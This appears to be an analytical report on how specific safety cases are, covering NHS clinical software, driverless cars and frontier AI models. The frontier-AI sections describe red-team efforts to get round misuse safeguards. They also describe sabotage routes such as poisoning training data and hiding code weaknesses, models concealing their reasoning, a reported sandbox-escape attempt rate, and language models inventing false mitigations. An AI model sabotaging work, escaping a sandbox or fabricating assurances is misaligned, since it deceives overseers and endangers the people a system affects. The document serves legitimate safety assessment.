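Even an unbiased person can do safety work that has no chance of finding anything. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses "probative blindness" to describe safety activities that provide assurance even where it is unwarranted, and identifies it in past accidents and in everyday safety work.

QinetiQ's signature is a clear example. Its representatives had not read the reports, so the company would have signed whatever was in them. The signature therefore had no weight as evidence by Bloomfield and Rushby's measure, but it still helped persuade people that the work was finished.

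Suppose, as a less obvious case, that the hospital holds a monthly meeting to discuss wrong doses that doctors have reported. Nobody reports any for a year, and the safety case cites twelve meetings without an incident. But the hazard is that doctors don't notice wrong doses, and they can report only the ones they notice. The record would be the same if the model had put a wrong dose in every tenth letter and no doctor had spotted one. Meeting every week wouldn't help, however conscientious the people attending were.

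Confirmation bias and probative blindness need different remedies. A trial run by a biased author can still show that a system is unsafe, as long as someone makes sure that the trial is fair. A blind activity has to be changed so that an unsafe system would produce a different result from a safe one. The hospital could replace its meeting with an audit of signed letters. It could also plant a fault to find out whether an existing review is blind. For example, a manager could swap the ratings of two hazards before sending the log to an independent adviser. If the adviser signs it, that suggests the review is blind.

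### Is the method to blame?

Kelly had described many of these failings in 2008, a year before Haddon-Cave's review. *Are Safety Cases Working?*, which Haddon-Cave recommends, lists seven traps. Kelly calls treating the document as the goal the biggest trap. The others are apologetic cases, misleading summaries, routine cases that give detail without an argument, cases that go unused once written, teams with nobody to challenge the author, and diagrams that dazzle people. If these are traps, authors can learn to avoid them, and bad safety cases do not show that the method is flawed.

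Haddon-Cave largely agrees. He calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, but he also thinks that in some fields they had become part of the problem. In his report on the loss of the Nimrod, he blamed the people who had done the safety case work badly, and he wanted the ministry to keep using safety cases. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* goes too far when it says the report blamed the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss.

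British regulators have sided with Kelly. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, has a chapter on pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod safety case and on Kelly's traps. The Office for Nuclear Regulation includes the shortcomings of the Nimrod case in an appendix to its guide for inspectors.

Kelly's defence is reasonable, but if its supporters blame every failed safety case on bad practice, no failure can count against the method, and the claim "safety cases work when people do them properly" becomes boilerplate too. A fairer test is how often ordinary teams, with ordinary budgets and deadlines, produce a case that finds real problems. If most of them fall into the traps despite manuals that describe the traps, the method is partly at fault. Nobody seems to have good figures on this.

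### What templates save and what they hide

An argument template is a reusable argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. A good template saves authors from inventing every step and reminds them of side claims they might forget. It also helps reviewers compare safety cases. Lee and colleagues complain that one team's "robustness claim" may now mean something quite different from another's.

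They therefore offer a classification of claims, arguments and evidence for AI systems, along with templates that combine them. A claim may, for example, concern what a model can do or a limit that it must stay within. An argument may be a comparison, a causal explanation or an estimate of risk, and the evidence may come from experiments, experts, formal methods or use in the field. They also supply four ready-made combinations (which they call patterns) for situations that are common in AI:

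- developers discover a model's capabilities through evaluation
- there is no agreed right answer to test against, so the author compares the system with an existing one
- the model keeps changing after release
- the decision depends on whether a risk exceeds a threshold

These difficulties are real, and an author who has never written a safety case would probably do better with such a template than with a blank page. Problems arise when the author fills it in mechanically. For example, a template for the second situation might read: "[System] is no worse than [baseline] at [task], as shown by [evidence], so its risk is acceptable." The hospital might write: "The drafting tool is no worse than junior doctors at recording doses, as shown by the supplier's evaluation, so its risk is acceptable."

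Every blank is now filled, but the words "so its risk is acceptable" were already in the template, and the hospital has not had to think about them. Junior doctors may make too many mistakes themselves. Lee and colleagues note that the human or automated systems used as baselines often never had formal certification. Even if the doctors' error rate is acceptable, the tool might be more dangerous at the same rate, because fifty doctors make different mistakes, while one model may misread the same abbreviation on every ward.

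A safety case template usually has blanks for names and numbers, with the reasoning already written out in full. This encourages boilerplate, because the reasoning that links evidence to claims is often the part that depends most on the system. If a template has 30 fixed steps of reasoning, and each independently has a 97% chance of being sound for a new system, there is about a 60% chance that at least one is unsound. A better template would leave a blank for the reasoning and put a question beside it, such as "Why would a failure on the ward also have shown up in this test?"

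Feakins and colleagues consider a safety case a changing document about one context, so they object to a proposal by Clymer and colleagues to turn safety case arguments into hard standards. Their objection seems right for AI systems at present, because a fixed argument about a language model may stop being true whenever the supplier updates the model.

Lee and colleagues also describe a "validator", a tool that a regulator or accredited assessor would use to check a safety case for integrity, completeness and consistency. A simple version could have flagged the Nimrod's open hazards in seconds, but it could not have detected that "Tolerable" was the wrong rating for H73. A team that has to satisfy such a tool before a deadline will also feel some pressure to put something in every field.

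### When a language model fills in the blanks

Lee and colleagues' plan also includes a "builder", software that would help developers construct a safety case from their risk assessments and update it automatically after each round of tests. A language model could do much of the writing. That would remove one of the few limits on boilerplate, since consultants used to have to pay someone to type a report thick enough to impress.

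A language model could also produce text that is specific but false, which is a less familiar problem. With access to the hazard log, it can put the right version number, ward and job titles into every paragraph, so the text no longer looks generic. If an entry has no mitigation, the model may invent a plausible one, such as "The software alerts the signing doctor when a dose on the chart changes", when the software has no such alert. That sentence isn't boilerplate, but it may be more dangerous than marking the entry "Open", which at least lets the reader know that nobody has dealt with the hazard.

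Reviewers could easily miss such inventions. If the model has made up ten of the 500 statements in a safety case, a reviewer who checks 20 at random will miss all ten about two times in three. One precaution is to require a link from each statement to a record that existed before the model wrote anything, and to leave the field empty if none exists.

Comparing a language model's draft safety case with an expert's measures how similar the two are. Boilerplate is very similar to other safety cases, so a boilerplate draft can score well. It would be more useful to give the model records with several tests missing and count how often its draft leaves the gaps visible.

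It is probably safer to use language models to criticize safety cases than to write them. Carlucci and colleagues used them to propose ways in which control over an AI agent could fail. If a model proposes an implausible scenario, a person wastes a few minutes on it, but an unfounded reassurance may stay in the document for years.

### Tests that a reader can apply

A reader can look for boilerplate without knowing much about the system. The simplest test is to ask whether a sentence in the safety case would still be true of another system, preferably one that turned out to be dangerous. "An independent adviser has signed off the safety case" was true of the Nimrod aircraft, so it gives little reason to trust a medical AI tool.

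A sentence can fit two systems and still be informative. Two hospitals that use the same tool in the same way can honestly make the same claim about it. The reader therefore needs to compare it with a system that differs in the respect that matters, such as a hospital where doctors sign without reading. The test also won't catch details that a language model made up, which may fit only one system and still be false.

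Another test is to negate the claim, which passes if the reader can describe what would be different if it were false. "We take a proportionate approach to risk" fails. No company would say that its approach is disproportionate, and it is hard to say what an inspector would see at one where it was. "The chief pharmacist can suspend the tool at night" passes. Its negation is also embarrassing, but it describes a recognisable hospital, where someone phones the pharmacist at three in the morning and the tool keeps running.

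The most demanding test is to ask which result would have changed the conclusion. The hospital with the monthly meetings would struggle to name one. A hospital that had set a limit of 2.5% missed errors before its trial could name that limit immediately and show when it was set. Authors can invent a good answer afterwards, so the reader should also ask what did change, such as a claim that was withdrawn or a feature that was removed. If nothing changed in four years, it is more likely that nobody was looking for faults than that the first design was excellent.

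## How specific are the safety cases of hospitals and driverless-car makers?

Two industries already write safety cases for products that contain AI. In England, the National Health Service (NHS) has one standard for companies that make digital tools and another for the organisations that use them. A hospital can satisfy these standards without measuring anything. In the United States, developers of driverless vehicles can follow a voluntary standard, UL 4600. It calls for measurements, but the developers keep most of them private.

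### The two NHS standards

DCB0129 applies to makers of health software, and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy it. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* that a maker writes one safety case per product, which every customer can reuse, while each hospital must write its own for each product it deploys. This division is sensible because the maker of a drafting tool should know how often the model gets a dose wrong, but only the hospital can find out whether its night staff read the drafts.

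The work has four main parts:

- A clinical safety officer, who is a clinician with training in digital safety, carries out the assessment. The training typically takes 9 to 12 hours.
- NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, asks for a hazard log that follows every hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with dates or version numbers.
- A risk matrix turns the likelihood and severity of each hazard into a rating.
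- The safety case report summarises the evidence and argues that the product is safe.

Risk matrices are often imprecise. The NHS's *111 Referral Standard*, which covers referrals from the urgent advice line, defines likelihood in words. A hazard has medium likelihood if it is "Possible", and very low likelihood if the possibility is negligible or nearly so. Suppose a hospital group tolerates 50 wrong doses a year among 1,000,000 AI-drafted notes and wants to rate that hazard. The rate is 1 note in 20,000, which sounds negligible, but it is also about one wrong dose a week, so at least one in a year is almost certain. Because the matrix doesn't specify whether likelihood is per note or per year, one safety officer could correctly give the hazard the lowest rating and another the highest. Adding a unit and a range of numbers to each row would fix this.

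The hazard log's columns have a similar problem. NHS England's template includes "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls", but according to Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6* (2025), the standard does not define existing controls, and what organisations write in these columns varies enormously. One hospital might count the doctor's check as an existing control and rate the initial risk of a wrong dose as low. Another might rate the risk as high and lower it after adding the check. Both logs would end with the same rating, but only the second would show how much that rating depends on the doctor's check.

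A hospital can also start from text that someone else wrote. Concentric, which sells software for recording patients' consent, offers customers a *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template* with a blank for the hospital's name. The template already states that all hazards are acceptable or tolerable and need no further mitigation, and it concludes that the evidence shows the product to be appropriate for clinical use at the hospital. It does leave room for the mitigations that the hospital must put in place itself, and a small hospital might struggle to write anything as good. But the template should also leave a blank where it states that the hazards need no further mitigation, because nobody can know that before looking at the hospital.

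### How many tools have a safety case?

In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England. Of these, 204 replied and 178 gave figures, totalling 14,747 deployments of digital tools. A product used by ten hospitals counts as ten deployments, because each hospital needs its own safety case.

Not every organisation could give the status of its tools, so these figures cover only some deployments. Of 9,292 deployments, 17.3% had safety case reports from both the maker and the organisation using the tool. Of 8,536 deployments, 70.1% had neither. Some had only the maker's report (8.7%) or only the using organisation's (4.6%). The median hospital trust had both reports for about a quarter of its tools. Thirteen organisations, including one with 50 tools, had both for every tool they used, so full compliance is possible.

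These figures cover digital tools in general, most of which probably contain no AI. They also depend on what each organisation counts as a tool. Trusts reported between 3 and 1,115 tools, and one thought that the standards covered only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records). Oskrochi and colleagues think such narrow readings hide an even larger gap. At least two of the four sell clinical safety services, so they have an interest in finding a gap, but the numbers come from the organisations.

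"Fully assured" in this study means only that both reports exist. The researchers did not assess their quality, and they mention cases that were barely adapted templates, had not been updated when the system changed, or came from another organisation. The share of these deployments with two good safety cases must therefore be below 17.3%, possibly far below.

A missing report doesn't make a tool dangerous. A council of clinical safety officers argued in 2024 that older systems that had run for years without trouble were likely to carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues answer with examples of faults that lasted for years. From 2009 to 2016, one supplier's version of QRISK2, a calculator for the risk of heart disease, misread medical codes, and the error affected at least 260,000 people. As with the Nimrod, years of apparently safe use were weak evidence of safety, because nobody was comparing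 the calculator's results with the right answers.

### What the NHS asks of AI scribes

The versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 in force in late 2026 date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that they do not adequately address AI, including AI scribes. The public consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*. NHS England plans to publish a summary of the responses and a proposed approach before revising the standards.

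The standards also have limited legal force. NHS England writes that health bodies must "have regard to" them, though Oskrochi and colleagues call them legal requirements. Parliament has since created a stronger duty to comply and extended it to IT suppliers, and NHS England will probably apply this duty to the revised standards.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its second version, tells hospitals to complete the DCB0160 documents and names several hazards, such as missing critical information, incorrect information and delayed output. The main mitigation is that users "review and approve any product outputs prior to further actions". This is slightly more specific than "Clinicians review the output", because an auditor could look for notes that were used before anyone had approved them. It still doesn't specify what the user compares the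 note with or how many errors may get through. The guidance also lists overreliance on the tool as a risk and recommends regular audits of clinical documents, which gives good support to a hospital that wants to measure its doctors' performance.

The guidance also tells hospitals to define metrics for accuracy, reliability and uptime. It suggests 99.9% uptime, which allows just under nine hours of downtime a year, but lets each organisation decide how to measure accuracy. That is partly reasonable, since a heart clinic and a care home can tolerate different mistakes. But a hospital's contract could guarantee that the scribe is available while its safety case has no figure for how often the scribe is wrong.

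NHS England keeps a registry of scribe suppliers, who certify themselves. Its staff carry out only "preliminary completion checks", confirming that the documents are there. NHS England also promised example hazard logs and safety cases, at first for early 2026, but a later schedule spreads the additional guidance over 2026 and 2027. Good examples might help more than another list of headings, as long as hospitals don't copy the conclusions along with the format.

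These safety cases became more important in July 2026, when the rules for medical devices changed. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to health executives, announced new guidance from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Under this guidance, some scribes that only transcribe and summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review do not count as medical devices. NHS England's own guidance had treated AI summaries as likely to make a scribe a device. The DCB standards apply either way, so they provide much of the oversight of exempt scribes that device regulation might otherwise have shared.

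The exemption depends on review by a clinician. The letter asks hospital boards to assure themselves that users remain responsible for checking the output, that staff receive training and that someone monitors the risks. A board could confirm all three points at a hospital whose doctors miss two thirds of the errors, because the letter doesn't ask it to find out how well the review works. The Royal College of Physicians objects in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that the change moves responsibility for inaccurate notes towards individual clinicians and trusts. It adds that similar products may face different rules depending on how their makers describe them.

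The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) may eventually lead to more precise documents. According to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, its 44 recommendations include contracts that state who must deliver each risk control, and plans that set limits in advance on how an AI device may change. Such a plan would help when a supplier replaces the model after the hospital's trial. But the plans are for AI-enabled devices, so a scribe that the MHRA has exempted might not need one.

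### How UL 4600 works

In 2020, UL, an American standards organisation, published the first edition of *UL 4600*, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its principal author was Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. The standard requires developers to provide a safety case, but it sets no limits on crash rate or stopping distance and lets developers choose their own sensors and software.

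The standard contains very long lists of topics for the safety case to address, including pedestrians and other road users, machine learning, maintenance, software tools and data connections. Koopman calls them "did you think of that?" lists. Some items are mandatory. Developers can omit others only if they explain why the items do not apply or why another approach is adequate. The rest are only recommended.

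This is a compromise between the two kinds of regulation that Lord Cullen compared after Piper Alpha. The developer still decides how to deal with a hazard such as a dirty camera lens but can't overlook it, and an assessor can go through the list and ask for each answer. The lists help prevent hazards from being left out, but they don't ensure that the answers are good. A developer might address the item on dirty lenses by writing that it has considered the risk and finds it acceptable, which gives the assessor almost no information.

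UL 4600's safety performance indicators partly remedy this. Koopman defines an indicator as a measurement, compared with a threshold, that bears on a claim in the safety case. For example, a developer might claim that its cars leave cyclists enough room, and set a limit on how often a car may pass within a metre of a cyclist. If the fleet exceeds the limit, that is evidence against the claim even if nobody has been hurt. The developer decides what to measure and where to set the limit, so it can choose an easy one, but once the limit is written down, the developer's own data can prove the claim wrong.

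### What Waymo and Aurora have published

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Aurora develops driverless trucks and started commercial runs without a driver between Dallas and Houston in 2025. Both have publicly described their safety cases, but neither has published a complete one with the supporting evidence.

Aurora's *Safety Case Framework* (2021) shows the upper part of the argument as a tree of claims. The top claim is that Aurora's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Below it are five more, each with further claims under it: the vehicles are proficient in normal driving, they fail safely, the company keeps improving them, they are resilient to foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy. Outsiders can look for missing claims, but they can't test much because the published version doesn't give a number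 for "acceptably safe" or include the test results.

Before its launch, Aurora regularly published one number, the Autonomy Readiness Measure, which showed how much of the safety case for its first route was complete. Investors could use it to judge how close the company was to launching. As a safety check, it measures only completeness, and the result depends on who decides that a claim is complete. A similar measure for the Nimrod would have risen sharply when the project team marked the open hazards "Tolerable".

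Waymo has published less about how its argument is structured but more of its measurements. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò et al., 2023) defines the goal as the "absence of unreasonable risk" and divides hazards into those that come from the design of the vehicle's hardware and software, from how it behaves in traffic, and from running the service. A later Waymo paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), describes the criteria the company uses to decide whether a new software release is ready. Readers learn what Waymo considers, but not the pass marks for a particular release or how close that release came to failing.

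Waymo's published claim about avoiding collisions is much more definite. As a benchmark, its engineers modelled a human driver who is never impaired and always watches the danger. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon et al., 2022) reconstructed fatal crashes in simulation and put first the model driver, then Waymo's system, in the place of the person who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions, and Waymo's system avoided 75%. Because the claim has a measure, a benchmark and a defined set of cases, another team with the software and the reconstructions could check whether it is true. However, nobody outside Waymo has the software, and doing well in old crashes is weak evidence about mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

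Aurora has disclosed its tree of claims and Waymo has disclosed measurements, which are different parts of a safety case. Anyone who had both for the same vehicle could check much of the argument.

### What Waymo's crash rates can support

Waymo's best public evidence comes from its cars on the road. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million miles its cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. Their paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal Traffic Injury Prevention. The researchers compared the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, using police records to estimate the human rates.

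Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Serious crashes are rare, so the first figure has a wide margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain such large differences. The researchers work for Waymo, but outsiders have a way to check the count because American developers must report many of their crashes to the federal government.

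These results support the claim that Waymo's fleet, on those streets in those years, injured people less often than average human drivers would have. That is an important claim, and few AI products have anything like this evidence for theirs. It is narrower than "absence of unreasonable risk" in several ways:

- The average human driver is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Beating that average is easier than beating the attentive driver in Waymo's simulations.
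- The results don't cover motorways, and 56.7 million miles is too few to establish much about deaths.
- Waymo updated its software many times during the study. The figures describe a series of versions, whereas the safety case for a new release has to be about that release.
- A crash rate doesn't count dangerous acts that happen to end well. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall to correct software that had let its cars drive past stopped school buses.

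The illegal passing of school buses shows why a safety case should make separate claims for separate hazards. If Waymo's safety case claimed only that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers, illegally passing a bus would not count against that claim until a child was hit. A separate claim that the cars stop for school buses would be shown false the first time a car failed to stop.

### A mitigation that was too loosely stated

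A car that stops in the road after a minor crash may cause another crash. To reduce this risk, cars run by Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, would often pull over after a minor crash.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, and the car then tried to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath it. California suspended Cruise's permits later that month, and in November the company recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the recall notice, the system could make a car pull over after some crashes when it should have stayed where it was.

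An engineer can easily test the mitigation "After a collision, the car pulls out of traffic", but it isn't specific enough because it omits the condition that makes it safe, which is that nobody is under or against the car. A team using HAZOP would have had a fair chance of finding this omission, because asking "What if the car has hit something other than another vehicle?" would soon have led them to consider a pedestrian. Once the condition is written down, the developer also has to show that the car can detect whether it is met. The car's sensors could not do this reliably, so the safer rule was for the car to stay put whenever there was doubt.

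### What each sector makes a developer write down

| | NHS standards | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety case | The maker, and then each organisation that deploys the product | The developer |
| How authors find hazards | A clinical safety officer leads the assessment | The developer's own analysis, plus long lists of matters to address |
| What a rating or claim rests on | A risk matrix, which may use only words | Evidence, including measurements with thresholds that the developer chooses |
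| Who checks it | Each organisation is responsible for its own compliance, with no central monitoring | An assessor independent of the authors |

The NHS has the better rule about the setting in which a system is used. A driverless-car developer might argue that its tests in Phoenix also apply to another city, but a hospital can't rely entirely on the maker's safety case, because DCB0160 covers the hospital's own staff and wards. This should make hospitals' safety cases more specific, and it probably would if hospitals had more time to write them. But the median trust has 49 tools, and safety officers may have had only 12 hours' training, so many hospitals will be tempted to use the supplier's text.

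UL 4600 has the better rule about measurement. If the NHS adopted safety performance indicators in its revised standards, a hospital could still write that doctors review every note, but it would also have to state how many missed errors would make it stop relying on that review. The maker could supply the counting method, and the hospital would count missed errors on its own wards. Most hospitals could probably do this for one or two serious hazards per tool, which would be more useful than a matrix that rates forty hazards "Possible".

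## How specific are the safety cases written for frontier models?

Developers of frontier models have no shared standard like UL 4600 or the NHS's, so each company decides what to put in its safety case and what to call it. A reader can compare these documents by picking one hazard and tracing it to a mitigation, then to a measurement, and finally to a result that would have changed the decision. The documents that companies have published usually include the mitigation and often a measurement, but they usually don't say what result would have changed the decision. The most complete example is a safety case written for a hypothetical company.

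### A worked example for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer therefore has to show that the safeguards limit misuse enough, rather than that the model is too weak to be dangerous, as in the cyber inability template. The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a threshold *T* to the expected harm per year, which the developer could measure in deaths or money.

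Clymer and colleagues are exact about whom they have in mind. A "novice" has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and a misuse attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. The safeguards include training the assistant to refuse, filters on requests and answers, identity checks, account bans and rewards for people who report weaknesses. The developer turns tests of these safeguards into an estimate of yearly risk in four steps:

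1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm.
2. A red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer records how long each member spends and grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards).
3. The developer adds the time that account bans would have cost, which it estimates separately, and fits a curve to the results.
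4. An "uplift model" converts the extra time into expected harm.

The last step works because people give up. Someone who would spend six months on an attempt gets less far if half of that time goes on getting round safeguards. The formula for the yearly risk is

> *R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how long people persist, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who puts in time *t*. The developer calculates *R* with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant, and subtracts the second from the first.

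Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people a year make an attempt. Eight give up after one month and two after six months, and each success would do $1 billion of damage. Without an assistant, the two persistent people each have a 1% chance of success and the others have none, so the expected damage is $20 million a year. With an assistant that has no safeguards, the chance of success is 1% after one month, 4% after three and 10% after six, so the expected damage is $280 million. Now suppose the red team finds that the safeguards double the time everything takes. Six months' effort then gives the 4% chance that three months' effort gave before, and one month's effort gives none. The expected damage is $80 million, $60 million of it added by the assistant. If *T* is $100 million, the developer may release it.

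Readers can find mistakes in an argument this explicit that they could not find in a claim like "Our safeguards reduce misuse to an acceptable level." As printed, the formula for the risk with no assistant uses the chances of success with an unsafeguarded assistant. In the example, the risk added by the assistant would then be $80 million minus $280 million, so the assistant would appear to make the world safer. This is surely a slip, because the definitions make clear what the formula should contain.

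Most of the numbers that go into the calculation are guesses:

| Input | Where the developer gets it |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Experts' judgement |
| How long people persist | Experts' judgement |
| Damage from a success | Experts' judgement |
| Chance of success with no assistant | Experts' judgement |
| Chance of success with an unsafeguarded assistant | Experts' judgement, using tests of the model |
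| How quickly a novice makes harmful requests | Experts' judgement, using tests of the model |
| Time needed to get round the safeguards | Red-team tests |

If the experts in the example had guessed twenty attempts a year instead of ten, the assistant would add $120 million and the developer could not release it, even though the red team's results would be the same. Clymer and colleagues want the experts to err on the side of caution, but the evidence they list that the experts have done so is "Expert assessment". Unless that means different experts, the experts would be assessing their own caution.

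The model also makes six simplifying assumptions, some of which Clymer and colleagues say are false. For example, it treats the number of attempts as fixed and assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. An assistant that encouraged more people to try would break both assumptions. Clymer and colleagues think a developer can make every assumption cautious enough, and the evidence for this is again expert assessment.

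The safety case is more convincing about what should happen after release. The red team keeps looking for weaknesses, including ones that outsiders have shared, and the developer keeps updating the risk estimate. If the risk is forecast to exceed *T*, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary, but they show how to test it by simulating a deployment in which a method of defeating all the safeguards suddenly appears. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because attempts to cause harm are slow, so a response within one month would be in time. The same response would be too late for a harm that someone could cause in a few days, and they leave such harms as an open problem.

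The only evidence that the developer would respond within a month is that its policy requires it to. In a footnote, Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response before release. A record of such a drill would be much better evidence than the policy.

A reader can therefore trace this hazard from the novice through the safeguards and the red team's hours to a yearly sum, but the case ends with a variable, *T*, whose value the developer has to supply. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but they believe it is still generally better than no model. That seems right, mainly because the model shows which guess matters most.

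### Anthropic's risk reports

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would, without being told to, act in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

They deliberately called the document a risk report instead of a safety case because they were describing the risk they saw, not claiming to have met a threshold set in advance. This is honest, since a threshold chosen after the result proves nothing. But it also makes the top claim almost impossible to falsify, because if the risk turned out to be five times what they believed, nobody could say whether it was still "very low".

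Further down, the report is much more definite. It covers nine routes to catastrophe, such as deliberately poor safety research, hidden weaknesses in code and tampering with the training data of later models. For each one, Anthropic names the factors that reduce the risk and estimates their strength. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then reviewed the claims one by one. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agrees with the overall conclusion and with Anthropic's assessment of all nine routes. For two of them, targeted sabotage of safety research and the poisoning of training data, METR found significant gaps in the information, though none big enough to change the conclusion.

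METR had more to say about three general claims that support the whole argument. It agreed with the first, that Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work. But it thought the model might reliably do hour-long software tasks with very expensive support, such as a program that runs it a thousand times and takes a vote among the answers. The claim therefore needs to specify another operating condition, how much computing power the user will pay for.

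METR only "mostly" agreed with the other two claims. The first was that Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks. METR objected to the word "complex" and suggested stating how long a task must be before the model can't do it while hiding its reasoning. This is practical because METR already measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. The second claim was that Opus 4 is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same across interactions. METR's main disagreement with the report, which bears on both claims, was that the model might act on bad goals almost by instinct, without writing them out in its reasoning, and that Anthropic's tests would not necessarily reveal this. METR considered this unlikely in such a limited model, and the possibility lowered its confidence only slightly.

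METR also rejected an inference Anthropic had drawn from how easily people can trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model could not carry out complicated plans. METR replied that it is barely evidence at all, since being easy to trick has little to do with being capable.

METR also asked Anthropic to say which evidence is critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence had come out differently. METR classed this as a minor issue. Identifying the critical evidence is also the most demanding test of whether a safety case is boilerplate, and a long report by careful people had not fully met it.

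Anthropic does pass the test of whether anything changed. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and the final version listed three, partly because Anthropic had revised the report. Bowman and colleagues say that the exercise also led them to rewrite their threat models and change how they train models.

The public could not have repeated METR's review. Anthropic showed METR the unredacted report, a draft internal review and data from its alignment tests, and let it interview employees. METR considered the redactions justified and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. Only two mattered to its verdict. One hid an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and the other hid details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. A reader who wants to know whether the report also applies to Opus 4.1 therefore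 has to rely partly on METR's word. METR itself had to assume that Anthropic made many of its statements in good faith, and it could not publish the company's answers to its checklist of assumptions.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed a version of the sabotage report from 11 February and a revision it received on 3 March. According to METR's full review (2026), Anthropic showed METR five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. Any expert reader would probably have most of the same questions, but has no one to ask.

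Under its Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026, Anthropic began to publish broader Risk Reports. In one section of the first report, it argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models pose a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the argument inadequate. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

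Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model. METR said the sample was too small, the answers too coarse and the framing poor, and its earlier research had shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. If all 20 people in a hypothetical sample said the model can't replace a researcher, up to about 15% of their colleagues could still think it can, by the rule of three. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also found that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely.

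This review shows why a reader should not judge a safety case by whether its conclusion turns out to be true. If Anthropic had used the same survey for a more capable model, the argument would have looked just as good, but the conclusion might have been false.

A developer can report an exact test result without stating what result would be acceptable. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that, according to Anthropic, a later model, Opus 5.5, tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. Another team could try to reproduce that figure if it knew the test and what counted as an attempt. Whether 1.5% is acceptable depends on how often people will run the model in similar conditions and whether the sandbox holds. At that rate, the chance of at least one attempt in a hundred runs is 78%.

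### What OpenAI has written down

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 concern training. OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the guidelines are fairly exact about who does what:

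- Another member of the team writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the safety case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The people responsible for the training must reply.
- Three senior people review the case: the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
- Auditors receive enough access to confirm that the case is valid.
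- If someone finds a problem that could void the case, such as a new security hole, a plan for pausing all the affected training takes effect immediately.

These are improvements. Carlucci and colleagues could not tell from public documents who at a frontier developer has the duty to pause a model, and OpenAI has now named three people who can stop a training run. The same three people accept the residual risk of any run they approve. The dissent resembles the opposing team that Bloomfield and Rushby proposed, but it comes from only one colleague.

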